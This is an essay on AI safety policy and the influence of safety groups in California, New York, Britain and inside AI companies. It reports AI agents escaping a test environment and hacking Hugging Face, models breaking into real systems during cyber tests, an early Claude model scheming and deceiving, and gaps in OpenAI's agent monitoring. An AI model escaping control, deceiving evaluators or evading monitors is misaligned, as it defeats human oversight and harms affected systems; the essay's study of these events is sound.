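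The safety groups' claim is less direct, but it passes the hoop test because they proposed safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the computing cluster first. All four were in SB 1047 months before the experts began work. Newsom also announced the expert group together with his veto of the bill, so without SB 1047 he would have had much less reason to convene it. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 as well, along with a newer group, the Secure AI Project.

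The groups probably forced the subject onto the agenda, and the experts then made a version of the law acceptable to Newsom. If so, the groups deserve much of the credit for the law's existence but less for its final wording. California, home to most of the leading AI companies, might have passed some sort of disclosure law by 2026 anyway, but the veto shows how reluctant the governor was, and Congress passed nothing similar in the same period.

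### Enforcement in California so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, six weeks after most of the law's duties took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. As the accusation shows, outsiders can use the law to compare a company's conduct with its published plan, but they cannot impose a fine or make the attorney general seek one.

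A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, asking a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

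The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. Unfair-competition claims in California can rest on a breach of another statute, so the case may also rely on SB 53. But if Bonta wins on the older laws alone, the safety groups can take little credit, since he could have brought the case without their statute.

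The complaint also shows how little a reporting duty may reveal. Bonta alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it happened, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than eighty times during testing. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't apply to incidents the company fails to notice. The law also defined critical safety incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model, for example, counted mainly when it caused death or injury.

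Newsom responded before the lawsuit, signing the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. In it, he told officials to study a wider definition that would include the recent incidents, and to consider a "kill switch" for frontier models and independent verifiers based inside the companies. CalMatters noted in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) that he was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

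When the officials reported in November, they recommended state safety standards for all AI companies and mandatory independent testing, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They also recommended powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The four outside advisers included Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Rob Reich, a former adviser to the American AI Safety Institute.

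These are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The closest to new law are two bills he signed in September, which set up a system for certifying independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors. The state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for verifiers and until December 2027 to prepare the register. Requiring companies to use the verifiers would take further legislation.

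Sponsors of SB 1047 could fairly say that events have proved them right about shutdown, but they would find it harder to show that their campaign brought the idea back. In his order, Newsom cited rogue agents, attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, and calls for regulation from inside the industry. Any of these could have persuaded a governor who had never heard of SB 1047 to act, though the bill's existing text probably made the task easier.

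### What New York kept

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Two Democratic legislators, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, sponsored it, and Encode campaigned for it. The bill banned the release of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

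Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes modeled on SB 53 before she signed the bill that December. The changes removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the fines by 90%, to the $1 million and $3 million reported in Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The law now covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The sponsors did keep a reporting deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's usual fifteen days, and they got a new state office to receive the reports. Developers must register with this office, publish safety frameworks and file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office can also recommend changes to the law. It hired its first full-time employee in September, less than four months before enforcement was due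 to begin, so it may struggle at first to check what the companies send.

EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to bring cases under the act. But registration is due by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, so it has not yet forced anyone to comply.

How much the RAISE Act achieves depends on what it adds to California's SB 53, because mostly the same companies already have to publish safety frameworks under that law. It adds faster reports, registration, a larger fine for repeat violations and a new office. These additions are useful but fairly small. Bores and Gounardes have a strong claim to credit for them, since they wrote the original bill and the Californian law Hochul was working from lacked these provisions. It is harder to say how much Encode and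 other groups added to what the two legislators would have done anyway.

### Can Washington undo the state laws?

State laws last only as long as Congress and the courts allow, and opponents have tried several times to override them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the Senate removed by ninety-nine votes to one. Supporters tried again in November through the annual defence bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) announced that thirty-six state attorneys general had written to Congress to oppose the ban, which stayed out of the final bill.

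President Donald Trump then turned to executive action, and in December 2025 he ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into overriding those laws, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* called the inquiry part of a wider effort by the administration. A presidential order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a particular law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

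The laws have held up so far. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and New York is going ahead with registration. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a law of this kind, which takes effect in 2027. As more states pass such laws, more officials have a reason to defend them, but the White House's complaint about a patchwork of conflicting rules also gains some support. The three laws are similar, which weakens that complaint, so Hochul's concessions may have made the RAISE Act more durable as well as less demanding.

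Safety groups can take only part of the credit for this. The attorneys general were defending their own powers, and in their letter they emphasised risks to children. Such a broad coalition would probably have formed even if no state had regulated frontier models.

### Demands that have only reached the agenda

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and leaders of several rival companies agreed.

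Amodei gave details in a November essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the industry write rules to suit itself.

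Neither the letter nor Amodei's plan has become law, although parts of the plan resemble existing rules. The EU requires providers of the riskiest models to assess them, and New York will require quarterly assessments from January. The European code provides for outside testing, and California is preparing to certify verifiers. None of these laws imposes a waiting period or lets a government block a training run in advance. California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement comes closest, but it is still a recommendation. In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed a bill that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down.

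The calls for pacing reached at least one government. Newsom mentioned them in his September order, which is good evidence that they helped put stricter rules on California's agenda. However, he had told officials to study verifiers inside the labs two months before Amodei's November essay appeared, so the essay did not prompt that instruction.

Amodei is also an unusual challenger because he runs one of the companies that the law would bind. His support may still help the safety groups, since legislators are less likely to believe that a rule would ruin an industry when one of its leaders is asking for it. But a company that wants such a rule can follow much of it voluntarily, so the law matters more for binding its competitors and for holding the company to the rule if it later changes its mind.

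### Do voluntary bodies prepare the way for law or delay it?

Supporters of early, light rules argue that governments cannot regulate well what they do not understand. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer with contributions from Ziosi and others, describes an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report presents SB 53 as a partial way out, because it makes companies disclose evidence that legislators can use later.

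Early bodies also train people. One of the report's writers has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Cavanaugh and Camilleri make a similar point about Britain, where the institute has brought technical experts into government for less than they could earn in the private sector. If Parliament gives the institute a right to inspect models, it will already have inspectors, while New York has to hire them shortly before its law takes effect. But Cuéllar now works at Anthropic and an adviser to the Carnegie report works at OpenAI, so the companies gain some of this expertise too.

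The opposite view is that a voluntary body can take the place of a law. A minister facing calls for regulation can say that the institute's experts are already checking the models. The institute needs the companies' goodwill, which gives it a reason not to demand powers over them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. Companies can also use one set of commitments to argue against another, much as OpenAI did with the European code in its letter to Newsom.

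Britain's record fits both views. Three years of voluntary testing have produced expertise but no statute. However, ministers had other reasons to hesitate, including wanting to attract American AI companies and stay on good terms with Washington, so they might have delayed just as long without an institute. California moved faster, passing a law on verifiers within a year of SB 53. That gives the first view some support, though SB 53 was a statute with fines from the beginning, and the rogue agents of 2026 would have put pressure on any government.

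MPs have now asked for the institute to be given the powers it lacks, and what happens next will be a fairer test of the British case. If ministers cite the institute's voluntary work as a reason to refuse, the fear that such work causes delay will look justified. If Parliament grants the powers and the institute's staff can use them within months, the early seats will have been worth much more than they have produced so far.

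| Case | Stage in December 2026 | How binding | Attribution to safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **British institute** | Voluntary testing, no statute | Not binding | Strong for the tests |
| **EU code** | In use, with enforcement of the AI Act since August 2026 | Code voluntary, Act binding with large fines | Strong for the code's detail, weak for the link between seats and the Act's duties |
| **SB 1047** | Passed, then vetoed | Never took effect | Strong for the bill's contents |
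| **SB 53** | In force since January 2026 | Binding, but companies write their own plans and fines are small | Moderate for the law's existence, weaker for its wording |
| **RAISE Act** | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | Binding from that date, with small fines | Strong for the two legislators, moderate for outside groups |
| **California's new recommendations** | Agenda | Not binding | Weak, because the 2026 incidents are a strong rival cause |
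| **"Pacing the Frontier"** | Agenda | Not binding | No rule to attribute yet |
| **Amodei's proposals** | Agenda | Not binding | No rule to attribute yet |

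## What have AI safety groups gained from seats inside AI companies?

People who worry about AI have good reason to seek seats inside AI companies. There they can see systems that legislators haven't heard of, and a company can change how it tests a model in an afternoon, while a law on frontier models can take years to pass.

AI companies are also harder for critics to hold to account than governments. Voters can remove a minister, citizens can ask a court to review a regulator's decision, and most democratic governments have to release at least some of their papers. An AI company doesn't have to give its critics comparable powers unless a law or contract requires it, and the company usually drafts the contract. It can let an evaluator in for three months, refuse requests for particular files, insist on reading and editing the report before it is released, and then decline to renew the arrangement.

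A company accepts safety researchers when it lets them in and takes their judgement seriously. It changes its practice if it then trains, tests or releases models differently. It is under a binding constraint only if it cannot return to the old practice at will. Outsiders can easily confuse these three outcomes because companies tend to announce them all in similar blog posts.

### What METR could see and say

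METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what frontier models can do and how they might cause harm. It assesses companies instead of campaigning against them, so it is not quite a challenger in Gamson's sense, but many safety campaigners want such evaluators to have a larger role.

In October 2026 METR reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's case that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers never intended. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

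METR's reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

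Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. Still, even an unused veto makes a set of reviews harder to interpret. Suppose METR wrote ten reviews, four of them harsh, and a company blocked two of the harsh ones. Readers would see eight reviews, 25 per cent of them harsh, compared with 40 per cent of the original ten. Anthropic let such a critical review through, which is some evidence that it does not use its veto this way.

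The review was unlikely to delay anything. It came out on 20 October, about three months after it assessed the models, and METR could not have stopped a model even if it had found the risk to be high. An alarming verdict would have embarrassed Anthropic and perhaps interested a regulator, but the company would still have decided how to respond.

By then Anthropic had offered METR better terms. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) announced that a METR team was getting access like an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. It also wanted evaluators who held no shares in the company they were assessing. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that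 the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

Redaction mattered a great deal in METR's next major publication on the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between August and October the evaluators had access to test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and researchers who could explain the numbers. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been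 surprised by a rate 1.3 or three times the earlier one.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR was free to say so and to say which conclusions depended on it. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, since a method for speeding up AI research is about as valuable a trade secret as an AI company can have. But readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

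The access did give the public a fuller picture than the company had offered. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

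Anthropic sets these thresholds itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated one for automated AI research. METR could publish its disagreement but could not make Anthropic treat the threshold as crossed.

### Has an outside evaluation changed a release?

The clearest public case is from 2025. Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it often schemed and deceived. Apollo advised the company not to release that version, even to its own staff. Anthropic trained the model further, released a later version that May, and published Apollo's advice alongside it.

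The order of events fits the claim that Apollo made a difference, but Anthropic's own testers had also found problems with early versions, and companies normally keep training a model before its final version. Apollo may only have added urgency to fixes Anthropic would have made anyway. Anthropic was also free to ignore the advice.

METR's reviews have mostly come too late to affect a release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the model's potential for sabotage in March. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a separate argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. The evidence relied heavily on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

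METR accepted the conclusion anyway, largely because of evidence gathered since the release, including its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, but customers had already been using the model for three months.

There is better evidence that evaluators change practice. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff gathering transcripts for METR in August then noticed a batch the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others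 as serious.

This happened before METR had assessed anything. Having to hand over the files was enough to make the company recheck them. The account is fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent a story about overlooking a break-in.

Similarly, from 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's system for catching misbehaviour by its internal agents. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that they found several new vulnerabilities. The researchers could read OpenAI's code and gave the company a 61-page internal report, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). OpenAI told METR that it had since patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards,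 but METR had not checked this.

If the patches work, the two visitors probably deserve much of the credit. OpenAI could still choose not to fix the next set of flaws, or not to invite anyone to look for them.

OpenAI's biggest changes of plan that summer seem to have begun inside the company. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of a model called Astra after the company's own tests showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. On 18 August OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. X-Risk Daily also reported a delayed release that week. METR was investigating the break-in but did not publish its report until late August, so the published report cannot have caused either decision, though OpenAI may have heard some of the findings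 earlier.

### A fifth of the computers

Staff who work on safety can influence a model long before an evaluator sees it, but they depend on their employer for the resources they need. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who then sat on the board, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years.

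Few challengers have been welcomed so warmly, but the promise was vague. It could mean that the team would have the use of a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power throughout the four years, or that OpenAI would spread that fifth evenly over them. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold by 2027, the team's share of the total in the last year would be 2 per cent on the first reading and 0.5 per cent on the second. The promise also had no yearly schedule or independent auditor, so nobody outside the company could show that OpenAI was behind.

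Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power and that OpenAI had come to put products ahead of safety. *Fortune* reported that month that the team had never received anything close to the promised fifth. The seat had produced some published research by then, but OpenAI faced no penalty for dropping its promise.

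That same month, reporters revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company withdrew the threat after the reports. Former employees' silence before then was poor evidence that they were satisfied.

A dispute in October 2026 raised similar worries about current staff. On 1 October, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, a spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their own account in a letter to the company's safety oversight groups.

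Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

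OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, but it gave few details.

These accounts conflict over OpenAI's motive, but parts of both could be true. The researchers might have broken a real rule for what they thought were good reasons, and OpenAI might have enforced it sincerely and still frightened their colleagues. It would help to see the messages to METR, the wording of the rule, and how OpenAI had treated employees who were equally careless with product information.

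The dispute matters to evaluators whichever side is right. METR learns a good deal from talking to staff, and it will learn less if they think they could lose their jobs for answering frankly. California's whistleblower law offers limited help because it protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the authorities or to the right people inside the company, but not employees who report one to METR.

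### Promises that companies can rewrite

Most leading AI companies publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Safety researchers inside and outside the companies developed the idea, so the spread of frameworks is one of the movement's larger successes. Companies have since tightened some of their commitments and loosened others.

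| Date | What the company did | Effect on its commitments |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones | Loosened |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrowed the insider threats that its security standard had to withstand | Loosened |
| May 2025 | Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them | Kept at a cost |
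| September 2025 | Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, and models that might resist shutdown, to the risks it covers | Tightened |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to stop on its own if it could not make a model safe enough | Loosened |
| February 2026 | Anthropic committed itself to publishing regular risk reports | Tightened |
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development | Kept at a cost |

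Anthropic's change in February 2026 is the most important of these, because its original promise came closer than any other framework to something that could stop development. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but it applied just as well when Anthropic made the promise in 2023. The main change since then was that the company had more to lose by stopping, and if it could drop the promise for that reason, the promise was never much of a constraint.

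Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who had worked on SB 53 for the campaign group Encode, listed the change among his complaints about Anthropic that autumn. In the exchange that followed, Amodei defended the revision as necessary for flexibility, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally.

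Anthropic published the second document to comply with SB 53, which requires a company to follow the safety plan it publishes under the law. If a company puts its ambitious promises in a separate document, the attorney general can enforce only the modest ones in the plan.

Some of the change in company practice has been towards more openness. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented the company's first report of this kind as practice for possible future obligations under its framework. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on the same day. Within months Anthropic had committed to producing the reports regularly. In early 2026 Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a trial assessment of their internal agents, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

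A company can also fail to keep a commitment without revising it. Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse that the company had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An outsider who checked the framework during that time would have found the commitment unchanged.

Very few people can stop a revision to a company's safety framework. Under Anthropic's framework before the February change, the chief executive and another senior officer proposed amendments, and the board approved them after consulting an outside trust. METR, the customers and the safety staff had no vote. SB 53 does not let California refuse a change either.

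### Trustees, directors and attorneys general

If only a board can stop a revision, safety advocates have an obvious reason to want board seats. In November 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive. Several board members had ties to AI safety. On 17 November the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

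The board's stated reason was a lack of candour, so the dispute was not simply about safety. Still, the directors lawfully used one of the strongest powers any company can give its overseers, and their decision lasted less than a week. The employees had more leverage than the board because, like Piven and Cloward's car workers, they could stop production.

Anthropic chose a different structure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that would eventually let it elect a majority of the board, and it is entitled to notice of some major decisions. It appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, to the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both are experienced in business, and neither was known as a critic of AI companies.

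A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The design also left enforcement to the company and to groups of large, long-standing stockholders, so members of the public could do little if they thought the trustees were failing in their duty. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has now filed for a stock-market listing. Its future shareholders may be less supportive of the trust than its early backers were.

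OpenAI's safety and security committee has the more direct power to halt a model's release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. OpenAI created the committee in 2024 and could at first have abolished it just as easily. The attorneys general of Delaware and California made that harder in October 2025, when OpenAI needed them not to oppose its plan to make its business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission.

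Attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California attached conditions. The nonprofit kept control of the company and the power to appoint and remove its directors. The committee had to remain part of the nonprofit, with authority to halt a release even if OpenAI's own framework would permit it. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before major changes to its governance.

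| | Strongest power on paper | Who outside the company can enforce it | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's trust** | Electing a majority of the board | Large, long-standing stockholders | Several directors appointed |
| **OpenAI's committee** | Halting a release | The two attorneys general, through their conditions | Possibly the delay of August 2026 |
| **The attorneys general's conditions** | Keeping the nonprofit in control | The attorneys general, in court | OpenAI accepted them to complete its restructuring |

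The delay of August 2026 is hard to classify. Unless the committee published its decisions, outsiders can't tell whether it insisted on the delay or managers decided by themselves and told the committee afterwards. A power to halt releases can also work without being used, if managers hold back a doubtful model because they expect a refusal. But most members of the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's board when the conditions took effect, which makes a refusal less likely.

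These conditions come closer to a binding constraint than any other arrangement inside an AI company. OpenAI cannot drop them on its own, and a public official can take the company to court over them. They do not specify when the committee should say no, so how much they constrain OpenAI depends on Kolter and his colleagues.

People without seats at OpenAI deserve much of the credit for keeping its nonprofit in control. OpenAI had planned to end that control. In April 2025, a group that included former employees published an open letter urging the two attorneys general to block the plan. On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general. The letter probably helped, though both attorneys general already had a legal duty to protect charitable assets, and Elon Musk was suing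 OpenAI over the same plan. Some of the signatories had worked on safety at OpenAI, and they may have had more effect on its structure after they left.

### The case for quiet influence

People who work on safety inside AI companies often say that outsiders miss most of what they achieve. When a researcher persuades a colleague to run one more test or drop a risky training method, the company doesn't issue a press release. Working there also gives researchers access to the strongest models, which they need in order to study how those models go wrong. If they all resigned, the companies would presumably keep building models with fewer people to object.

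Amodei makes a related argument for the company as a whole. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier raises standards for everyone by showing that safety is practical. In his reply to Calvin, he listed commercially costly decisions by Anthropic, including delaying a model called Mythos, blocking many uses related to biological weapons and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to act.

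Anthropic's own disclosures are some of the better evidence that insiders have influence. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses several awkward admissions in the company's August document. In one case, agents had run without monitoring or restrictions while having access to sensitive resources. In another, training had put pressure on the written reasoning that people use to check what a model is doing, which could teach the model to hide its thinking. Anthropic probably did not have to publish all of this, so somebody inside the company must have successfully argued for candour.

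The counterargument is that safety staff also help their employers by making products more reliable, reassuring customers and regulators, and attracting recruits who would not work for a careless company. Less than two months after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. An insider could reply that the pace would have been faster without safety staff, or that it is better for Anthropic to lead than someone else. These replies may be right, but an insider could make them at any pace, so they need more specific evidence.

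The most useful evidence would be a dated release plan, a written objection from the safety staff, and a later plan with the change they had asked for. A note in which a manager cited the objection as the reason for the change would be even better. Evidence that the change had a downside for the company would also help, since a company might welcome an objection that suited its schedule. The documents could stay private, because METR's staff at Anthropic could read them and confirm the reason for a particular delay without describing the model.

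Insiders would also need to count the objections that failed. Safety staff who got changes to three releases have a good deal of influence if they asked for changes to four, but much less if they asked for changes to forty. In the second case, the company might have been going to make those three changes anyway. Insiders who remember only their successes can't tell these cases apart any better than outsiders can.
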